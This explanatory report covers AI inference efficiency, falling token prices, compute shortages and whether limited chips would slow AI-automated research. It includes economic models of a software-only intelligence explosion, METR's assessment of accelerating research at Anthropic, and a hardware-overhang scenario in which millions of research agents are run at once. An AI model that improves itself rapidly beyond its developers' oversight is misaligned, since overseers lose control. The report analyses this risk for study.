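### Software for serving models

Operators have several ways to get more answers out of the same chips. One is speculative decoding, in which a large model checks a small model's guesses. In 2022 Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google made an 11-billion-parameter model two to three times as fast this way without changing its output. If the large model accepts each guess with probability p and the small model makes k guesses, the average pass produces this many tokens:

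tokens per pass = (1 − p^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − p)

With four guesses and an 80% chance of accepting each, that is 3.4 tokens, for which the chip does the arithmetic of five.

Operators can also compress the KV cache. KIVI, a method that Zirui Liu and colleagues published in 2024, stores the cache in 2-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. It cut peak memory use, including the memory that holds the model, by a factor of 2.6 with almost no loss of quality. The chips could then handle up to four times as many requests at once, which raised their output by a factor of 2.35 to 3.47.

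Agents benefit most from reusing cached text. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) reports that providers charge about a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens. If 95% of an agent's input is already in the cache, as in the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, the input bill falls to about a seventh of what it would be without caching. The 3.7-fold gain in the WEKA and Nebius test also came from reusing caches.

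Finally, an operator can put prefill and decode on separate machines. DistServe, a 2024 system that does this, handled up to 7.4 times as many requests within set time limits as systems that did both on the same machines. The gain is smaller for operators who care more about cost than delays. Researchers at the University of Washington and Microsoft estimated that a similar system, Splitwise, could produce 2.35 times as much output for the same money and power.

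These gains can't simply be multiplied together. A compressed cache, for example, lets a chip serve more people at once, which uses up the spare arithmetic capacity that speculative decoding needs. Most large operators probably use several of these techniques already, so they can't get the same savings again.

### Falling prices

Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a given score on each of six benchmarks. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. In March 2023 GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12. The price had fallen 300-fold in 21 months. Epoch AI's fitted trend for matching GPT-4's score is a 40-fold drop a year.

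The 900-fold rate evidently comes from a much shorter period. The cheapest model that could match GPT-4o on the same test cost $7.50 in May 2024 and $0.12 in December, about 60 times less. Extending the trend fitted to those seven months to a full year gives roughly 900-fold, but no price in the data fell that far in a year.

Prices are an imperfect measure of efficiency because they include the seller's profit and the cost of chips, and a company may sell at a loss to win customers. Small models that learned from larger ones also tend to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) warns against comparing price drops with estimates of training efficiency, because the two measure different things.

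The price of a token also doesn't reflect how many tokens a model needs. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. But each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026).

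*The Price of Progress* deals with this by multiplying each model's prices by the tokens it used to complete a whole benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the best-value models. The study then tries to isolate the effect of software:

| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
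| All best-value models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open models, after removing cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Anyone can host an open model, so sellers can't charge much more than it costs to run. The difference between the first two rows therefore roughly measures competition among the closed models. That competition apparently mattered a lot in mathematics. The last row is the study's estimate of software progress, about threefold a year on both tests.

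That estimate depends on counting only the best-value models. Among all the open models in the sample, the cost of a given science score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than cheaper hardware alone should have achieved. A careful buyer could get the threefold improvement, but many users probably got less.

Prices also fall more slowly for customers who stay in the same price range. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Companies seem to pass on much of the gain by offering better models at similar prices.

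### AI that improves the software

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves computer programs. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. This works only when a computer can score the result, as it can when the goal is to reduce computation.

AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also made a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, 23% faster at a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini. This shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time before. AlphaEvolve made another kernel, which compares tokens with one another, up to 32.5% faster.

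For a company of Google's size, 0.7% is worth a lot of money, but it is tiny next to the growth in hardware. A stock of chips that grows 2.5-fold a year grows by 0.7% in about three days.

*TasteVal* (October 2026) suggests that AI could find larger savings. It gave AI models and human experts the same machine-learning research problems, with up to 40 GPU-hours for experiments. Its "compute multiplier" compares how efficiently they turned that computing into results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 (95% interval: 1.15 to 4.37), significantly above the experts, while GPT-4 scored 0.03. Roughly speaking, Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the experts to make the same progress.

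The models were worse than the best human researchers at judging whether a result was real. Those researchers measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any smaller improvement, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On a larger project, a false improvement could waste far more computing than the model had saved.

### Why total demand still rises

The total computation used for inference is the product of three quantities:

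total = tasks × tokens per task × computation per token

Suppose people give a model a billion tasks a day, each task takes 1,000 tokens, and each token takes 10^11 FLOP. The total is 10^23 FLOP a day. A new model then does equally good work with a tenth of the computation per token. Because it is cheaper to use, people give it five times as many tasks, and many of them switch from short questions to agents, so the average task takes six times as many tokens. The total is now 3 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so operators need three times as much computing even though the same task takes a tenth as much as before.

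Economists call this a rebound, and its size depends on how strongly people respond to price. If the price falls tenfold, the total halves when use grows fivefold but doubles when use grows twentyfold. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) argues that AI is in the second situation, as coal was when better steam engines made it worth using in more places. AI use has grown very fast, but models also became more capable and better known over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from lower prices.

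In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model nearly as good as the American ones. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, largely because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. The biggest cloud companies still raised their capital spending by more than 70% that year. They had planned some of that increase before R1 came out, but they clearly didn't conclude that they needed less hardware.

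Electricity use has followed the same pattern. The IEA estimates that the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year because of improvements in both software and hardware. Yet AI data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. If the tenfold gain applied to everything they did, they would have done at least 15 times as much work. Major providers reported only about three times as many active users, so most of the growth would have to come from heavier use and from training.

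Even a small shift to agents can cancel out a large gain in efficiency. By the IEA's estimates, an agent task with reasoning uses about 160 times as much energy as a short question to a large model. If people replaced one short question in a hundred with such a task, total energy use would rise to about 2.6 times its previous level.

People also tend to want the newest model, and running it has become more expensive. *The Price of Progress* found that running the best available model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. A LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, finds that successful AI runs haven't become more expensive relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Both findings can be true because newer models can do longer tasks, for which a person would charge more. The computing per task can therefore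 rise even if AI's cost relative to a person's stays the same.

Better efficiency would reduce total hardware if it outpaced growth in use. This could happen if people ran out of worthwhile tasks or if most people were satisfied with a small model. Efficiency has reduced the hardware needed for a fixed level of ability, since the best open models that fit on a single consumer GPU trail the leading models by a year or less on several benchmarks. But it hasn't reduced the total used for AI. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

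If software improves threefold a year and each year's chips are 1.6 times as fast as the previous year's, the industry needs fewer new chips only if its workload grows less than 4.8-fold a year. The number of tokens models process has recently been growing about tenfold a year.

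## Does scarce computing hold back AI progress?

In 2026 AI companies couldn't buy as much computing as they wanted, yet their models kept improving quickly. That doesn't show that the shortage was harmless, because the companies' stock of chips was still growing fast, and nobody can see how good the models would have been with more.

AI does a growing share of AI research, which could make progress much faster over the next few years unless the research runs short of chips.

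### Signs of scarcity

The clearest sign that computing is scarce is the price of renting a chip. An older chip normally gets cheaper to rent as newer ones do the same work for less. But CNAS reported in May 2026, using figures from Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis, that renting an H100, a 2022 design, cost more than it had several years earlier. Customers would hardly pay more for it if they could easily get newer chips. However, rents mostly reflect computing that isn't under long contracts, so they can rise faster than a large developer's average cost.

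Anthropic also set stricter usage limits for its Claude models at busy times. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Todd thought Anthropic couldn't keep growing at its early-2026 pace because there wasn't enough computing. Its annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion works out at $68 billion a year, so growth slowed but remained very fast. A lack of chips is only one possible reason for the slowdown.

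Company leaders said much the same. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, described the company as "supply constrained even as we've been ramping up our capacity". OpenAI's Sam Altman said the bottleneck moves back and forth and was chips again. Microsoft had named energy as its main concern only a few months before.

Many people who say chips are short gain from saying so. Chipmakers can charge more and get longer contracts. A developer that complains of a shortage is also telling investors that it has more customers than it can serve. CNAS uses the shortage to argue for tighter export controls and more public funding of computing for researchers. Decisions that cost companies money are better evidence of a shortage than their statements. Anthropic loses money when it limits paying customers, and TSMC gave up sales when it turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom.

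According to CNAS, a developer without enough chips can limit use, raise prices, offer a worse product, train smaller models or cut research. Only the last two directly slow the development of better models, so a developer can protect its research for a while by making customers bear the shortage. Universities don't have that option. Congress approved $30 million for fiscal year 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to computing. CNAS calculates that private companies were investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar Congress approved.

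### Progress before and during the shortage

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Using data on models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change coming around April 2024. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses a different measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes about half the time. Growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

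Both changes came at about the time developers started building reasoning models. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning problems. Reasoning models use more computing per answer and more reinforcement learning, so their progress gives little reason to think computing doesn't matter.

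Most of that progress also came before chips became the main constraint. For 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports rapid gains in the abilities that matter for AI research, based on METR's tests of public models. It also reports that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that slower growth in computing would eventually slow everything else. Time horizons and computing both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on computing also produces better algorithms, so growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in computing. If training computing grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, its growth rate in doublings per year would fall by 43%, and time horizons would double about every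 12 months instead of every seven.

The model assumes that AI can't speed up software research without more chips, so we can't use it to predict whether AI will do so.

### A thousand times more researchers, but no more chips

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a formula that fits AI research well:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is the computing available for experiments, and L is research labour by people or AI systems. The number a sets the weight on computing, and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists express this ease of replacement as the elasticity of substitution, or substitutability, which equals 1/(1 − r). The inputs are complements, like cars and drivers, if the elasticity is below 1, and substitutes, like coal and gas in an electricity system, if it is above 1.

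Take a = 0.5 and start with K, L and Y all equal to 1. Now suppose AI raises research labour 1,000-fold while computing stays fixed:

- At r = −1, output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. The labour term has almost disappeared, and even infinite labour could not raise output above 2.
- As r approaches 0, the formula turns into the square root of K × L, which gives about 32.
- At r = 0.5, output is (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

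The table adds a smaller increase in labour and a value of r just below zero.

| r | Substitutability | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| near 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

The results differ by just over a factor of two with ten times the labour, but by a factor of 133 with a thousand times the labour. Several values of r can therefore fit data from a period when research labour grew modestly, yet lead to very different predictions about full automation.

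The example holds computing fixed, but the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Even at r = −1, output could keep rising with the supply of chips after the initial doubling. The example also leaves out the chips needed to run the AI systems doing the research. If better software cut the computing needed to run each system to a third every year, a fixed set of chips would take more than six years to support 1,000 times as many. It would take less time if AI made the software improve faster, which is the feedback that people in this debate worry about.

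*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several possible bottlenecks. Developers need computing to run the AI researchers, carry out experiments and train the next model. They could also run short of training data, or of human labour if AI can do only part of the research. Tadepalli leaves limits on experiments and training out of his model of automated research, so it shows when AI labour can replace human labour but not whether there would be enough chips.

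### Can researchers get round the shortage?

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that AI research needs more computing as well as more researchers. The two have grown together throughout the history of modern AI, so there is no record of what happens when only the number of researchers grows. Promising ideas can fail, and researchers usually find this out by training a model.

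Some ideas also show their value only in large experiments. The transformer already outperformed the older LSTM in small training runs, but its advantage grew with scale. Researchers limited to small runs would still have picked it, but they could easily have missed a method that was better only at larger scale. In 2024, OpenAI used far more computing for research than for its final training runs, which also suggests that progress depends on having enough computing for experiments.

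Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, answered this argument in 2025 in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He expects AI researchers to find ways round a shortage of computing, at least for a long time. They could choose experiments more carefully, design them better and learn more from each result. They could also experiment on smaller models and extrapolate the results to larger ones. As algorithms became more efficient, the same chips could run more experiments on models of a given ability.

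Davidson also points out that there are many ways to improve AI, and progress can continue as long as at least one of them needs little computing. Frontier models have grown faster than the computing available for research, so developers can run fewer experiments at frontier scale than before. Davidson sees no sign that this has slowed algorithmic progress.

Developers' current methods give this some support. Reflection AI tested changes to Beam on much smaller models. If the number of training tokens per parameter stayed the same, the largest of these would need about a fifteenth of the computation needed to train a full-sized model, and the smallest about a six-thousandth. In the TasteVal study, Claude Opus 5.5 also got more out of its computing than human experts did. But the study's problems were small, and an automated lab would need AI to do as well with frontier models.

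Even an excellent idea helps no one until a developer builds it into a model. If it changes the model's basic design, the developer may need a new training run lasting months. AI could reduce the number of failed runs, but developers would still have to wait for a training run for each new generation of models.

### Two estimates with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from 2014 to 2024 to study how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing got cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by buying much more computing per employee, computing and researchers are probably good substitutes.

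With this method, Whitfill and Wu estimated a substitutability of 2.58. At that value, and with a = 0.5, a 1,000-fold increase in labour would increase research output 330-fold.

They then repeated the estimate, but replaced the raw amount of computing with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its frontier models. The result was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

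The answers differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. A single operation became much cheaper, and companies bought so many more of them that wages shrank as a share of their costs, which is what one would expect if computing were replacing labour. But frontier models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

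The difference matters a great deal for a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and Wu show that if substitutability is below 1, this could happen only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider fairly implausible. If substitutability is above 1, it could happen even if ideas became harder to find, as long as research effort grew fast enough to make up for the added difficulty.

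Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. The biggest problem is that the companies didn't publish how much computing they used for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it always equalled a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that OpenAI used more computing for experiments and other research that year than for final training runs.

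That assumption affects the second estimate most. If research computing is always a third of training computing, the number of frontier experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. Only the number of employees still varies after they adjust for training computing, so the second estimate depends on hiring and hardly reflects how companies used their chips for research.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

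The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's unsigned summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal figures on test scores, computing used for training, headcount and AI use.

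METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or its models might be less tuned to the benchmarks than competitors' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

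METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it said this evidence could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it also includes the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would bear most directly on whether chips are holding research back. METR was able to publish its overall conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence.

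**What a doubling implies.** Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. The argument has three steps:

1. A model's ability depends on training computing as well as on algorithms. If both had contributed equally and only algorithms sped up, they would have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
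2. Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and r is near 0, output grows with the square root of labour. Labour would therefore have to rise four- to ninefold.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. To keep up the faster pace for several months, the increase might have to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a METR trial with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers thought that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

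The amount of code researchers produce is also a poor guide. METR (2026) analysed a report that Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. If code and other research work are strong complements, AI must have made coding at least 23 times as fast, with researchers spending the time they saved on other tasks. If extra code is more useful than this assumes, a much smaller speed-up could explain the same increase.

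If Cotra's first step is right, the assessment is also evidence about r. At r = −1 and a = 0.5, extra labour alone can at most double research output, so it couldn't make algorithms improve 2.5 or 3 times as fast. Either r is higher than −1 or Anthropic's research had more computing to work with.

**More computing for experiments.** Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that it did. METR ruled out faster growth in training computing, but that isn't the same as computing for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips, because they have more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses this formula:

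software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If research computing had grown no faster than before, a 2.5-fold speed-up in software would need 5.3 times as much labour. If the company increased labour and computing together, 2.5 times as much of each would be enough. In that case, AI would account for 55% of the part of the acceleration that METR attributes to it, or 44% of the total, and extra computing would account for 36% of the total.

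Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". One employee's remark isn't strong evidence, but we would expect such a remark if AI had removed the shortage of programmers and left a shortage of chips.

The weak point in Tadepalli's calculation is its assumption that a company can keep adding research computing at a constant cost. In 2026 Anthropic had to take extra research computing from customers or from training, or pay for expensive short-term contracts. The more the cost rose, the less computing Anthropic would have added, and the larger AI's share of the credit would be. But Tadepalli estimates that AI's share would reach METR's 80% only if the cost of extra computing rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

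Figures on how Anthropic divided its chips would help settle this. METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing. Publishing these figures regularly would show whether research computing grew along with the use of AI researchers.

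Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI makes progress about twice as fast as the best previous sustained rate. Cotra thinks the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold. These judgements depend partly on redacted evidence.

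Based on public evidence, AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic despite the shortage of chips. This doesn't show that AI could do so without more chips, because Anthropic was still getting more of them. The acceleration is also far too small to distinguish r = −0.2 from r = 0.5, since both give similar results at this scale.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when there are already enough computers to run AI much more powerful than today's software allows. If someone then finds the right software, it can spread quickly, because copying a program is much faster than building a factory.

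A tenfold gain in efficiency would match about two and a half years of growth in chip sales at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. If the gain came only from changing how chips serve existing models, operators could install the change within days or weeks. Smaller gains of this kind already happen. In one test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a scheduling change more than doubled output.

Some discoveries would take longer to work. A new model design would first need training, and it might run badly on existing chips, as capsule networks do, or need more memory than the chips have. The largest overhang would come from a method that suited existing machines.

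Another kind of overhang appears when a developer finishes training a model, because the chips that trained it can then run a huge number of copies. If every eight H200s could serve Kimi K2.6 to 178 users working with long texts, 100,000 H200s could run about 2.2 million agents at once. If those agents could do AI research, a developer could go from a few thousand researchers to millions within weeks of finishing the model. However, the agents and their experiments would have to share the same chips.

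The shortage doesn't remove this risk. Few chips are idle, but owners could move chips from chatbots or advertising to more valuable work. The shortage makes that move more expensive, since the owners would give up revenue from existing customers.

The idea also appears in arguments about when to develop AI. In 2023 Altman wrote that developing it sooner would probably make the transition more gradual, because there would be less of a "compute overhang". That argument is harder to rely on now, because OpenAI and its competitors have since bought millions of chips, and a sudden improvement in software would have far more hardware to run on.

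### Could AI speed up the hardware?

If chips limit AI research, AI could help by designing better ones. Chip designers already use it. In 2021 Google researchers described a system that arranged the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job they said took engineers months. Academic researchers later questioned whether it did better than existing tools, and Google replied that the academics hadn't trained the system properly.

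Other examples are less controversial. Nvidia's H100 contains nearly 13,000 copies of arithmetic circuits that AI designed. In 2022 Bill Dally said that moving Nvidia's library of basic circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take about ten people most of a year, but that a few GPUs running AI could do it in days. Google's AlphaEvolve found a way to remove unnecessary parts from a circuit for matrix multiplication, and Google planned to use the change in a future TPU.

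These tasks are small parts of a long process. Suppose a chip takes two years to design and another year to manufacture, test and produce in large numbers. If AI made the design work four times as fast, the total would fall from three years to one and a half. Even if the design work were instant, the rest would still take a year. AI could shorten some of the testing too, but every wafer would still have to pass through the factory.

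Better-designed chips also need the same scarce wafers and memory. They help mainly by getting more computing out of that supply, and the easiest gains of this kind, from tensor cores and numbers stored in fewer bits, have largely been made. Smaller transistors need a new manufacturing process, which takes years to develop.

AI could help existing factories sooner by finding faults and planning maintenance. If each layer of a 12-layer memory stack has a 1% chance of a fault, halving that chance would produce about 6% more good stacks. That gain is useful when memory is scarce, but it is smaller than one month of growth at 2.5-fold a year.

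Fabs and grid connections, which take years, will be the slowest to change. AI could speed up the engineering studies and help fill in permit applications, but it can't by itself pour concrete, build electrical transformers or persuade a town to accept a power line. Robots might eventually do more of the physical work, but somebody would have to manufacture them first. If AI designs a chip in 2027 that goes on sale in 2028, most of the fabs that make it will be ones that companies started building by 2026.
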